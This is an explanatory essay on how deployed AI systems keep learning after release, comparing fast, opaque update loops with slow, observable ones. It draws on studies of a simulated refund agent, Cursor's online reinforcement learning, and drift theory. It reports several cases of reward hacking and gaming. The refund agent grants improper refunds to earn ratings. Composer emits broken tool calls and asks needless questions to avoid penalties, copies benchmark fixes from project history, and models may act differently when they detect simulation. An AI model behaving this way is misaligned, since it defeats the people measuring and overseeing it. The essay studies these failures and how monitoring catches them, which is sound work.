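# How AI systems improve in deployment: fast, opaque updates against slow, observable ones

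## What makes a deployed system's learning loop fast, and what makes it observable?

An AI system can keep changing after its developer deploys it. A company may retrain the model on last month's conversations, an engineer may rewrite the instructions the model receives with every request, or the system may save notes on what worked and consult them later. A *learning loop* is the cycle in which people or software observe a deployed system's results, turn them into a change and deploy that change. An *update* is any lasting change to the system's behaviour that the loop produces.

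A learning loop's speed and its visibility are separate properties, though the usual contrast between fast, opaque loops and slow, observable ones combines them. Some loops update a system within hours, or within a single conversation, and nobody reads the changes. Others apply a change only after it has been tested and recorded in writing, and someone has approved it. A fast loop corrects mistakes sooner, while a slow one gives people a chance to catch a bad change before it reaches customers.

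Most of these systems are *agents*, programs that use a large language model to act (look up an order, pay out money) as well as write. An agent has two parts. The *weights* are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The *harness* is everything around the model that steers it: instructions, tool definitions, memory and the code that decides which step comes next.

### Once round the loop

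Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The shop accepts returns for 30 days. A customer asks for a refund on a jacket she bought four months ago, the agent issues it, and she leaves a five-star rating.

The shop's software stores the conversation, the payment and the rating, which together make up the observation. A person or program then has to judge it, which is difficult because what counts as a success by the rating is an error under the returns policy. Using the rating as the measure of success will make the agent more likely to give money away. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measured signal without doing what the designers wanted the signal to capture.

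Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, produced this failure in a simulation. Their service agent stored its past cases with their ratings and used them to handle later cases. Over 100 rounds, the researchers tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour held steady until it collapsed at round 60. They used the logs to trace the collapse to one unreasonable refund, granted between rounds 50 and 60, which received a high rating and led the agent to adopt the rule that refunds go with high ratings. One scenario and ten test queries are too few to establish how common this failure is, but the simulation shows that very little evidence can trigger it.

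The next stage turns the judgement into a *candidate*, a proposed new version that may replace the *incumbent*, the version now in use. The jacket case could produce a candidate that follows the rule "refunds earn high ratings" or one that follows "check the purchase date before paying". To replace the incumbent, a candidate must pass a test called a *gate*, which should distinguish between the two. For example, the shop might replay a few hundred old conversations for which its staff know the right outcome. If the shop accepts a candidate that does not improve true performance, it has made a *false commit*. A candidate causes a *regression* if it fails on cases the incumbent handled correctly, for example if it fixes the jacket case but starts refusing refunds to people whose kettle arrived broken.

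*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes nearly the same sequence for an agent dedicated to revising other agents' harnesses. This agent tests each revision on replayed records or on held-out tasks (those not used in writing the revision), and it promotes only changes that don't break previously solved cases.

The shop then releases the candidate, either to everyone at once or first to a small share of its traffic. The second, more cautious option is called a *canary release*, and it lets staff compare the candidate with the current version. Afterwards someone watches the results, and if wrong refunds increase, the shop restores the earlier version, which is called a *rollback*.

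Many real loops skip stages. In the simulation, the lesson went straight from the rating into use, with no gate and no staged release. In other cases, feedback never leads to an improvement. In *Learning Loops in the Age of AI*, Bosch and Olsson (2026) drew on years of case studies and on interviews with eleven industry experts in one round and six in another. They use "feedback" for data that comes back from a product and "learning loop" for the improvements that people or systems make from it. In their experience, most companies have ample feedback but do not automatically act on it.

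### Where a loop stores the lesson

The same lesson about refunds can end up in several places, and where it ends up largely determines how soon it can take effect and how much of it a person could read.

| Place | The refund lesson in that form | When it takes effect | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Small shifts in very many numbers, after training on judged conversations | After a training run and a swap of models | The training data and the test scores; the numbers mean nothing to a reader |
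| Instructions | A line telling the agent to check the purchase date | At the next conversation after the edit | The whole sentence, side by side with the old one |
| Memory | A note the agent saved about a past case | As soon as the agent retrieves the note | The note, if anyone finds it among the others |
| Skills | A written procedure for returns, which the agent loads when a return comes up | At the next return request | The procedure, step by step |
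| Tools | A refund function that rejects purchases older than 30 days | Once the new code is in place | The code, which a programmer can also run and test |

Updating a model's weights can be fast. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, has retrained and released a model in a loop of about five hours. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) points to a particular hazard of weight updates, catastrophic forgetting, which is a model's tendency to get worse at things it already did well when it trains on something new. For example, training on refund cases could change how the agent answers warranty questions, and no line in any file would show the change.

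Chase, whose company LangChain sells tools for building agents, also considers whom an update reaches. Developers usually change weights and shared code for every copy of an agent at once, whereas instructions and memory more often belong to one user, team or organisation. If a shop's agent learns a wrong refund rule, the error reaches every conversation when the rule is in the weights, but only one customer's conversations when it is in that customer's memory.

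*Deploy-time learning*, a personal note on software practice, compares three places where a system can keep what it learns: weights, which are durable but opaque; the text of a single session, which is readable but disappears when the session ends; and stored files, which are durable and readable. An update has to last, so only weights and files can hold one. Among files, the note ranks tests and code above remembered sentences, because a failing test is easy to notice, while memory entries can contradict each other without anybody noticing. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, trace many of the largest gains in agents' reliability to changes made around the model, with the weights untouched. Whether text is as effective as weights is an empirical question, and storing an update in a readable file helps people observe it only if they read the file.

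### Speed is a delay, not a count

The *speed* of a learning loop is how quickly evidence changes the system's behaviour. For the shop, we measure it from when the five-star rating or the accountant's complaint arrives to when the next customer with an old jacket gets a different answer.

A learning loop's speed is how quickly the system responds to what happens in deployment, which is different from how often it changes. Suppose a shop retrains its AI agent every night, but on conversations that reviewers judge six weeks late. The agent changes daily but takes six weeks to respond to any problem. Another shop edits its agent only three times a year but has a faster loop, because it makes each edit on the afternoon a problem turns up.

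Software engineers already distinguish the two. DORA, a research programme on how companies deliver software, measures *deployment frequency* separately from *change lead time*, the time a change takes to go from the code repository into live use. Lead time is close to speed as defined here, but it leaves out the time spent noticing a problem, understanding it and writing the fix. In a slow loop, most of the delay may occur in this earlier stage. The experts Bosch and Olsson interviewed said this stage is shrinking too, because connected products report errors continuously and companies can act within hours or days, where they once waited for a quarterly review.

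Agents can cut the delay to almost nothing by making updates while they are still working on a task. Chase calls this updating "in the hot path" and distinguishes it from updates that a separate job makes later from a batch of recent records. The batch job leaves time to run a test, though nothing requires one.

### Observability has three parts

A loop is *observable* when people can see what changed, why, and with what measured effect. In practice, this requires that people can read the change, that somebody measures its effect, and that the people concerned hear about it. A loop can meet any one of these conditions without the others.

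A reviewer who only reads an update can miss the harm it does. Shao and colleagues ran AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, on a set of coding tasks. After 20 rounds, the winning workflow had the model write three independent answers and then pick among them. A reviewer would have approved this change, but the agent's refusal rate on a test of requests for risky code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The researchers traced the fall to the picking step, which favoured the more detailed answer. When a request was malicious, the more detailed answer was also the more harmful one. Only a measurement of something other than coding skill could have caught this.

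When a model's weights change, people can usually measure the effects but can't read the change itself. A shop can run its agent's old and new weights on the same 500 conversations and find that wrong refunds have fallen from 20 to 5, while nobody can point to the part of the model that caused the drop. The shop might also read and measure a change without telling its telephone staff, who then keep promising customers what last week's agent would have done.

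*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says a full record of an update would include what changed, when and why, who approved it, and how it affected behaviour downstream. This log is part of a proposed release process in which monitoring prompts each update, every version undergoes comparable tests, and a rollback is ready. When Jiang and colleagues looked at more than 20 industry models across five fields, they found such practices unevenly developed and seldom combined into a reusable update process.

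### Four combinations

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a learning loop can be observable without being slow. In its experiment, one agent rewrote a coding agent's harness while the weights stayed fixed. The seven kinds of harness component were in separate files, and a version-control system stored each edit so that the loop could reverse it. With every edit, the rewriting agent had to record the failure that prompted it, the presumed cause, the tasks it expected the edit to fix and the tasks the edit might break. In the next round, the loop compared those predictions with the results and reverted edits that had not worked.

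Ten rounds took about 32 hours, or a little over three hours each, and raised the success rate on 89 command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. The loop tuned itself on those same tasks, so they were a weak check on its changes. On 500 software problems it had not tuned itself on, the new harness scored 75.6% against 75.2% for the original, while processing 12% less text. The recorded predictions covered about half of the tasks that later improved, but only one in nine of those that later broke. Observability here meant being able to see damage a round later and undo it, rather than predict it.

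| | Opaque | Observable |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | The simulated refund agent of Shao and colleagues: one high rating changes its conduct within ten rounds, with no gate | The harness experiment of Lin and colleagues: rounds of about three hours, each edit with a stated reason, a prediction and a check |
| **Slow** | A plausible case: a manufacturer retrains a model every quarter on pooled field data and replaces it in every device, with no published comparison and no notice | The release process that Jiang and colleagues propose: monitoring, comparable tests, recorded approval, rollback |

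The slow and opaque cell is the hardest to fill with a documented case, perhaps because a loop that nobody records leaves little to document. Bosch and Olsson describe slow, periodic central retraining as a typical pattern, but the idea that nobody records it is hypothetical.

The comparison between fast, opaque loops and slow, observable ones covers only two of these cells, which differ in both speed and observability. If the slow, observable loop makes fewer errors, the cause may be the delay or the gate and log. Comparing cells that differ in only one property can separate these explanations. Adding records and tests to a fast, opaque loop shows the effect of observability, and slowing the loop down without adding them shows the effect of delay. In practice, making a loop observable can also slow it down, since human approval and collecting enough cases for a fair test take time, though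 an automatic log adds almost none.

### Drift from outside and drift from within

A system's accuracy can decay for two different reasons. One is *external drift*, in which the world or the users change and the system does not. If a shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, an agent that still applies the old policy will give wrong answers. The supplier of the underlying model can also cause external drift by updating the model, since the shop doesn't control that change. *Deploy-time learning* lists vendor updates that break prompts nobody had edited.

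*Self-caused drift* is gradual change that a system's own updates produce. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of safety risks in agents' memories, cites the argument that small biases accumulate as an agent keeps updating itself and pull it away from its original objectives. In its example, a user tells a medical assistant that caffeine relieves headaches, the assistant stores this as confirmed experience, and its later advice relies on it. The collapse at round 60 in the refund simulation was also self-caused, though it was sudden. Shao and colleagues found a steadier decline in safety when they trained models for 200 steps on tasks the models had generated themselves, checking safety every ten steps.

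A frozen copy of the agent helps to show whether poor performance comes from its updates or from changes in the world. The shop keeps an old version, including its memory, and gives it the same current requests as the live one. If both do badly, the world has probably changed, but if only the live agent does badly, its updates are the likely cause. Shao and colleagues made a similar comparison in a separate test of memory. Models with a stored history often took actions that favored past ratings over the customer's or the business's interests, while the same models without memory never did.

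The distinction matters for speed because a faster loop shortens the time a system spends out of date but also gives the system more chances per week to cause its own drift.

### Yardsticks

The following measures make different loops comparable. *Total errors during adaptation* counts every wrong refund from the moment conditions change until the agent has adapted, including those caused by bad updates. The *share of harmful updates* is the proportion that make true performance worse. DORA's *change fail rate*, the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, is similar but misses harm that nobody notices, which is likely when a harmful rule earns five-star ratings. *Spread between runs* is how much results differ when the same loop restarts from the same point. Lin and colleagues report a single run of ten rounds, so the spread of their result is unknown.

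*Time to detect* runs from the release of a bad update until someone recognises the problem, and *time to undo* runs from then until the earlier behaviour is restored. DORA's recovery time covers deployments that visibly fail. When a fault isn't obvious, detecting it may take much longer than undoing it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the measures interact. The shop shortens its return window, and the old agent now makes 20 wrong refunds a day. A slow loop takes 14 days to release a correct update, and the agent makes 280 wrong refunds in that time. A fast loop corrects the agent after one day and 20 wrong refunds, but it keeps updating daily. One update in ten is harmful and adds 30 wrong refunds a day until somebody removes it, so 14 days of updates include 1.4 harmful ones on average. If detecting and undoing each one takes three days, they add 126 wrong refunds, and the fast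 loop's total is 146, fewer than the slow loop's 280. If it takes ten days, they add 420, and the total is 440. The two loops produce the same number of wrong refunds when detecting and undoing a harmful update takes a little over six days.

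## What is gained by learning from users within hours?

Cursor retrains two of its coding models on users' reactions, one in about two hours and the other in about five. A short cycle can make the training itself work better, and it can reduce the time a model spends out of date. Cursor's argument for short cycles is almost entirely about training. The measurements of how much worse a model performs when it is out of date come from systems that rank videos and advertisements, where engineers have compared delays ranging from minutes to months.

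### A reward for showing nothing

The older of Cursor's two loops trains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, each of which can end in an acceptance, a rejection or no suggestion. RL stands for reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a model's actions and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

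In Jain's simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. The model therefore scores best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real formula also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

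The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but useless suggestions interrupted them less often. For example, if users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, an invented figure, they would now reject about 30% fewer suggestions than before.

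### Why Cursor wants fresh data

Tab's training method relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, R is the reward for that action, and J is the average reward. The left side is the direction to move the weights to increase J. Cursor can estimate the average on the right side from its logs, but only if the actions in those logs came from the model it is now adjusting. Researchers call data from that model *on-policy*.

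Suppose Cursor's Tab model suggests too many long completions, users reject them, and one update fixes the problem. The logs from before the update still contain many rejected long completions, so if Cursor kept training on them, it would keep pushing the model away from long completions after the problem was fixed. To get usable data for the next step, Cursor has to release the new version and see how users respond. In September 2025, that took 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

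A company could stay perfectly on-policy without fast updates by releasing a model once a month and training it on that month's reactions. But it would get only 12 steps a year, while a five-hour cycle allows up to about 1,750. The number of steps matters because the model learns little from each one.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's larger model, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on live use. Software in the user's editor records how people respond to what Composer does. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) from sessions with the current version and turns the responses into rewards. It uses these to adjust all the model's weights, which produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the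 model. Cursor releases the checkpoint if it passes a set of evaluations without significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

Most coding models learn in simulation. The developer copies a software project into an isolated computer, sets a task and scores the result. Jackson and colleagues say this works well because a computer is easy to simulate, but the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate. Real users change their minds, leave things out and get annoyed, and a model of a user will get some of that wrong. Live sessions need no simulation. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, gave another reason for realism in the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He said models can sometimes detect that an environment is simulated, and that they behave differently there than in production.

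Live training has drawbacks, according to the same interview. In simulation, a developer can have the model attempt a task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. If 14 out of 16 attempts succeed, the two failures are informative. A live user supplies only one attempt, and when it fails, nobody knows whether the attempt was poor or the task was hard. Cursor compensates with very large batches, and its processors sit idle while the data comes in. A simulated training step takes five to fifteen minutes, and simulation completes 20 to 60 steps in the time live training takes to complete one. A strange answer in production also ends up in a customer's code, whereas in simulation it only wastes computing time. For that reason, Cursor can use live training only to improve a model that people already find worth using.

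Training can also tolerate data that is a little stale. In Composer's simulated training, attempts and weight updates run at the same time, so some of the data comes from a slightly older version of the model. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that runs the model during this training, guessed that this reduces training quality by a few percent and said the benefit of leaving fewer processors idle far outweighs the loss.

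### What the A/B test can show

Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, splitting users between two versions and comparing the results. With live training, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%.

Jackson and colleagues give no sample size, duration, starting levels or margins of error, and they don't say whether the percentages are relative. Chance is probably the smaller worry. If users had kept 80% of edits before the change (again an invented figure), roughly 8,000 independent edits in each group would be enough to reliably detect a relative gain of 2.28%. A service that collects billions of tokens every few hours has far more than that, even if many edits come from the same person.

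The choice of measures raises more doubt. Cassano said Cursor trains on signs that a user was happy or unhappy with an output, and these presumably include dissatisfied follow-ups. To that extent, the test confirms that training changed the number it was meant to change. The edit figure can also rise if the model attempts only safe edits, because more of those survive. Composer did drift in that direction at one point, and the post doesn't make clear whether the A/B test ran before or after Cursor corrected it.

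The test also doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because it compares a model that had live training with one that didn't. To measure the benefit of the five-hour cycle, Cursor would have to compare it with the same training released weekly, and it has published no such comparison.

Cursor's larger published gains came with named releases months apart. On CursorBench, a test built from coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the improvement to further pretraining on code and a large run of simulated reinforcement learning. These scores can't be compared directly with the A/B percentages, which measure something else. Soon after Composer 2's release, Cassano said that live training was continuing, with a new version every few hours. But Cursor's two later announcements don't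 mention it. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, credits harder simulated tasks and a new way of giving feedback in text. *Introducing Grok 4.6*, about a later model built with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, describes a longer training run and a wide range of simulated tasks. Product announcements can leave things out, so this is weak evidence that Cursor has dropped live training, but it means the A/B test of Composer 1.5 is still the main public measurement of the method.

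### Two reward hacks

In both reward hacks that Jackson and colleagues describe, as in Tab's scoring, the model could take an action that carried no penalty. Cursor gave Tab this option deliberately, because showing no suggestion is often right, but left it open to Composer by accident.

One case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw away any example that contained an invalid call, so a failed task was penalised unless it included a broken call. Reinforcement learning shifts probability from penalised behaviour to the alternatives, and Composer began to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

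The other case was harder to recognise because asking clarifying questions is often good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a bad edit by not editing, and it started asking questions when an edit was risky. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous rather than rush to change code, but the reward never made another question worse than an edit, however clear the request had become. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the rate stabilised.

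### Do real users expose a hack?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to scoring can contain a loophole. But they also claim that exploits are harder to hide. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there is no check outside the benchmark. Real users are trying to get work done, so Cursor sees each attempted hack as a bug report.

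The clarifying questions are poor support for this. Real users were involved throughout, and the reward computed from their behaviour encouraged the questions. Cursor caught the problem by monitoring a separate metric, the share of responses that contained edits. Cursor doesn't say in the post how it discovered the problem with broken tool calls. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That is true by definition, but both hacks arose because the reward didn't capture what users wanted.

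Monitoring can also catch unwanted behaviour in simulation. While training Composer 2, Cursor saw the model start to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and, at another point, use only the command line. It added rewards to discourage such behaviour. During the training of Composer 2.5, some tasks required the model to rebuild a feature deleted from a project. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and recovered the deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found both cases with automated monitoring tools, without involving users.

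Cursor's claim still has some merit. The leftover cache was useful only because someone had deleted a feature to create an exercise, and no such file exists when a customer asks for a new feature. Live training removes the loopholes that come from artificial tasks, but it introduces loopholes in how the company measures user satisfaction, which are harder to detect from a test score.

The edit rate would have missed many problems. It is an average, so if Composer halved its edits in only 1% of sessions, such as those in an uncommon programming language, an overall rate of 60% would fall only to 59.7%. It also counts edits regardless of their quality, so it would stay the same if a model replaced a risky but necessary change with a safe but pointless one. Some hacks please the user, as the simulated refund agent pleased its customers. Other harm appears too late to affect the feedback. Composer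 usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole can remain in a program for months, and Cursor's A/B test would count the edit that introduced it as one that persisted.

### The gate in front of each release

Composer's loop is fast, but Cursor tests each checkpoint before release, partly with a demanding benchmark called CursorBench. Its tasks require a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and its instructions are shorter and vaguer, as real requests tend to be. Cursor also has narrower tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions that need an answer but no edits. The last of these can catch a model that is too eager to edit, but a model that avoided work by never editing anything would get full marks.

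Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring, not this gate, with catching the fall in edits. Each step may have been too small for the gate to catch. If every checkpoint lowered the edit rate by half a point, none would show a significant regression from the one before it, but 30 checkpoints, about six days' worth, would lower the rate by 15 points. A gate for a fast loop therefore needs to compare each new checkpoint with a fixed older version as well as the previous one.

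Models can also game the tests. When Cursor examined how coding agents solve public benchmarks, it found Composer 2.5 searching a project's stored history for the commit that had fixed the bug and applying it. Using such tasks to decide which models to deploy would reward looking up answers. CursorBench avoids the most obvious version of this problem because its tasks come from private sessions.

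Composer's loop meets one of the three conditions for observability well, because Cursor measures effects before and after release. The model's weights are as unreadable as any other model's, but engineers can read the code that computes the reward, and they fixed both hacks there.

### What a stale model costs

The classic measurement of how update intervals affect predictions comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the first five days of a public seven-day record of advertising clicks. They replayed the last two days in 10, 50 or 100 slices, putting the latest weights into use before each slice, to imitate an update about every five hours, every hour or every half hour. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one, which is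 50% for random guessing.

| Update interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% | 0.24 points |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% | 0.34 points |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% | 0.37 points |

Shorter update intervals gave better results each time, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the interval should be as short as possible. But the gains diminish quickly. Updating every five hours captures about two thirds of the benefit of updating every half hour, and going from an hour to half an hour adds 0.02 points, not much more than the reported uncertainty.

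In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training beat batch training by 14% to 18% in AUC on each of seven days, a far larger gap than the simulated one. Liu and colleagues don't say how often the batch model was retrained, so the result can't be used to calculate how much AUC is lost per hour of delay.

ByteDance's system was built for speed, but only some of its parts needed fast updates. The live service gets new values for the numbers that represent individual users and items every few minutes, because those change fast, but ByteDance updates the shared part of the network only once a day, at a quiet hour. It also makes backups only daily. If one of 1,000 servers fails every ten days, each failure erases a day of learning from about 15,000 of 15 million users, and the engineers observed almost no loss of quality.

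In newer work, the harm from not updating a model ranges from slight to serious. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) compared models updated every ten minutes with a model that was not updated. Over one hour, the unchanged model lost between 0.19% and 2.24% in AUC, depending on which of three datasets was used. The paper cites industry studies in which AUC gains of 0.03% to 0.07% raised revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%, which explains why companies pursue such small improvements. It also reports that methods that save time by updating only a fraction of the weights accumulate errors, which the experimenters cleared by running a full update every hour.

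The loss from not updating a model is clearer over longer periods. For a search-advertising model, *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) found that a six-month-old checkpoint lost 3.40 points of its gain. Letting the stored summaries of users' histories go out of date did much less damage, and the paper recommends regular retraining over constantly refreshing the summaries. Cursor's situation is closer to that of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site where a language model suggests search queries to visitors. A ten-day A/B test in *AIGQ* (2026) showed that daily reinforcement learning consistently raised visitors' click rate. The test compared daily updates with none, so weekly updates might have done nearly as well.

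A system can also adapt to its users without changing its weights. *X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes an ad-ranking model that combines a stored summary of a person's older history with their most recent actions, which it reads afresh at each request. A click can therefore affect later ads without a weight update. The online shop could similarly have its agent look up the current returns policy before each refund, so a change from 30 days to 14 would need no retraining.

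These figures don't transfer well to a coding model. Liu and colleagues contrast language, whose patterns they say barely develop over centuries, with recommendation, where a user's interests can shift within a minute. A programming language doesn't change within hours. Composer will become outdated as libraries and Cursor's own tools change, but probably over weeks or months. The better argument for its five-hour cycle is therefore still the number of training steps it allows.

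The update cycle may have to lengthen because training on a result has to wait until the result exists. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often to judge a finished piece of work, which would make their verdicts less frequent but clearer. Cassano said Cursor was shortening the cycle while it worked out stable settings and would later have to extend it. Cursor has since weighted the training of Grok 4.7, a successor to Grok 4.6, toward problems that take many hours. In other settings, the length of the wait depends on what is being predicted. If a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days, it can take up to 30 days to check whether a prediction was right.

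## How fast should a system adapt, in theory?

A system that adapts to a handful of recent cases will often react to chance. Averaging over thousands of cases reduces this problem, but the system then responds to conditions that have since changed. Statisticians and learning theorists have worked out how to balance these two errors, and how the best balance shifts when results arrive late or every change carries a penalty.

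### Noise against lag

Suppose the online shop wants to know how often its agent currently handles a return correctly, and estimates this from the last n cases. Each case is either right or wrong, so chance affects the estimate. If σ² is the variance of a single case, the variance of the average is σ²/n, which shrinks as n grows. But the true rate is also moving, by an amount d with every case. The cases in the average are about n/2 cases old on average, so the estimate trails the truth by about dn/2. Adding the variance to the square of the lag gives the mean squared error:

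error² ≈ σ²/n + (dn/2)²

Its derivative with respect to n is −σ²/n² + d²n/2, which is zero at the best window:

n = (2σ²/d²)^(1/3)

For right-or-wrong outcomes, σ² is at most 0.25, which it reaches when the agent is right half the time. Let d be 0.0001, so the rate shifts by one percentage point every 100 cases.

| Window n | Error from chance | Error from lag | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 0.3 points | 7.1 points |
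| 368 (best) | 2.6 points | 1.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 10.0 points | 10.1 points |

The shop doesn't need to hit the optimum exactly. Any window between 250 and 550 cases keeps the typical error within 3.5 points.

Now suppose the shop handles 500 returns a day and its reviewers need a day to judge them. The lag grows to d(n/2 + 500), and the typical error at n = 368 rises from 3.2 points to 7.3. Shortening the window hardly helps, because the newest judged cases are still 500 returns old. The best window under this delay is about 204 cases, which still gives an error of 7.0 points.

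The same day's delay does little harm if the world changes ten times more slowly. The best window is then about 1,710 cases, and the delay raises the error only from 1.5 points to 1.8. The harm depends on how the delay compares with n/2, the average age of the data without the delay. The delay is 500 cases, while that average age is 184 cases under the fast drift and 855 under the slow one.

Updating less often increases error less than one might expect. Under the fast drift with no review delay, refreshing the estimate every 100 cases instead of after every case raises the typical error from 3.2 to 3.5 points, and refreshing it once a day, every 500 cases, raises it to 5.3.

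With the best window, the error grows with the cube root of d, so halving the error would require the world to change eight times more slowly. The same cube root appears in learning theory. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) summarises research since 1991 on training a classifier on the latest r examples while the data shift by at most Δ per step. The error from chance is of order √(ν/r) and the error from drift is of order rΔ, where ν measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The best choice of r gives a total error of order (νΔ)^(1/3), and no method can improve on that order in the worst case.

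To use either formula, a company has to know how fast conditions are changing, and it usually doesn't. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't need that information. It starts with the most recent example and keeps doubling the window as long as the estimate from the last r examples is close to the estimate from the last 2r. A large difference means the older half reflects different conditions, so the algorithm stops there. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best possible bound, but the constant can be large. In the shop's example, with the thresholds from their proof, the window would usually grow to 2,048 cases, even under favourable assumptions. That gives an error of about 10 points where 3.2 is possible, so a company would want to tune the threshold on its own data.

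Some changes are sudden, as when the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 and the agent's success rate drops overnight. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a tradeoff in choosing the window of data that software uses to detect such changes. A large window is more accurate but can miss a rapid change, while a small one catches sudden changes but may overlook slow ones. Some detectors therefore let the window grow until they find a change.

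### Late evidence calls for smaller corrections

A loop also has to act on its estimate, and if the evidence is late, a correction that looks proportionate can make the error worse. Let x(t) be the number of refunds above the right number on day t. Each day the loop removes a fraction k of the error from D days earlier:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−D)

The error shrinks to zero only if 0 < k < 2cos(Dπ/(2D+1)), where D is the delay in days. The upper limit on k is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one day and 0.28 with a delay of five days. *Optimality and sustainability of delayed impulsive harvesting* (2022) uses the same bound in a model of harvesting a population.

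The limit on k lies at the edge of stability, where the error swings for ever without growing or shrinking. Substituting such a swing, x(t) = e^(iθt), gives e^(iθ) − 1 = −k·e^(−iθD). The left side has length 2sin(θ/2) and angle θ/2 + π/2, and the right side has length k and angle π − θD. Equating the angles gives θ = π/(2D+1), and equating the lengths then gives k = 2sin(θ/2), which equals 2cos(Dπ/(2D+1)). One full swing takes 2π/θ = 4D + 2 days. With a five-day delay that is 22 days, long enough for staff to mistake the swing for a monthly pattern in customers' behaviour.

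With a delay of two days, the limit is 0.62. Suppose a policy change means that, from day 0, the agent grants 10 too many refunds a day. The table compares a loop that corrects all of the observed error (k = 1) with one that corrects 30% of it (k = 0.3).

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −20 | −10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
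| k = 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | −1.1 | −2.3 | −2.6 | −2.3 | −1.6 |

With k = 1, the loop has fixed the problem by day 3, but it is still receiving results from days 1 and 2 and corrects for them too. By day 5 the agent is refusing 20 refunds a day that it should grant. The loop then overcorrects in the other direction, and by day 10 the error is four times its original size.

Besides making smaller corrections, the shop can make the full correction once and wait for its results before making another. This loop makes 10 wrong decisions on each of days 0, 1 and 2 and none afterwards, for a total of 30. The loop that makes smaller corrections every day makes about 52 by day 10. The loop that changes less often therefore adapts faster, provided that the shop measures the error exactly and the correction works as intended.

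A similar rule applies in model training when many processors work at once and some compute their adjustments from slightly old weights. *At Stability's Edge* (2019) finds that for training to stay stable, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, has to shrink in inverse proportion to the delay. In numerical tests with random delays, the same relation held for the average delay.

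### How few updates are enough?

So far the loop has tracked a single quantity. More often a company has to choose among several options, such as two ways of answering a late return, and learns about an option only by using it. Theorists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, and each option an arm. They score a policy by its *regret*, the reward it loses by not using the best option from the start. If μ* is the best option's average reward and μ(a_t) is the average reward of the option used for customer t, the regret over T customers is

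R = Tμ* − Σ E[μ(a_t)]

For example, suppose one answer satisfies 60% of customers and the other satisfies 50%. If the shop gives the worse answer to 300 of 1,000 customers, its regret is 30 satisfied customers.

A policy that can change after every customer has a worst-case regret of order √(KT) for K options and T customers. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) asked how much larger the regret becomes if the decision maker sees results only at the end of each of M batches, as in clinical trials. The policy can then change M − 1 times.

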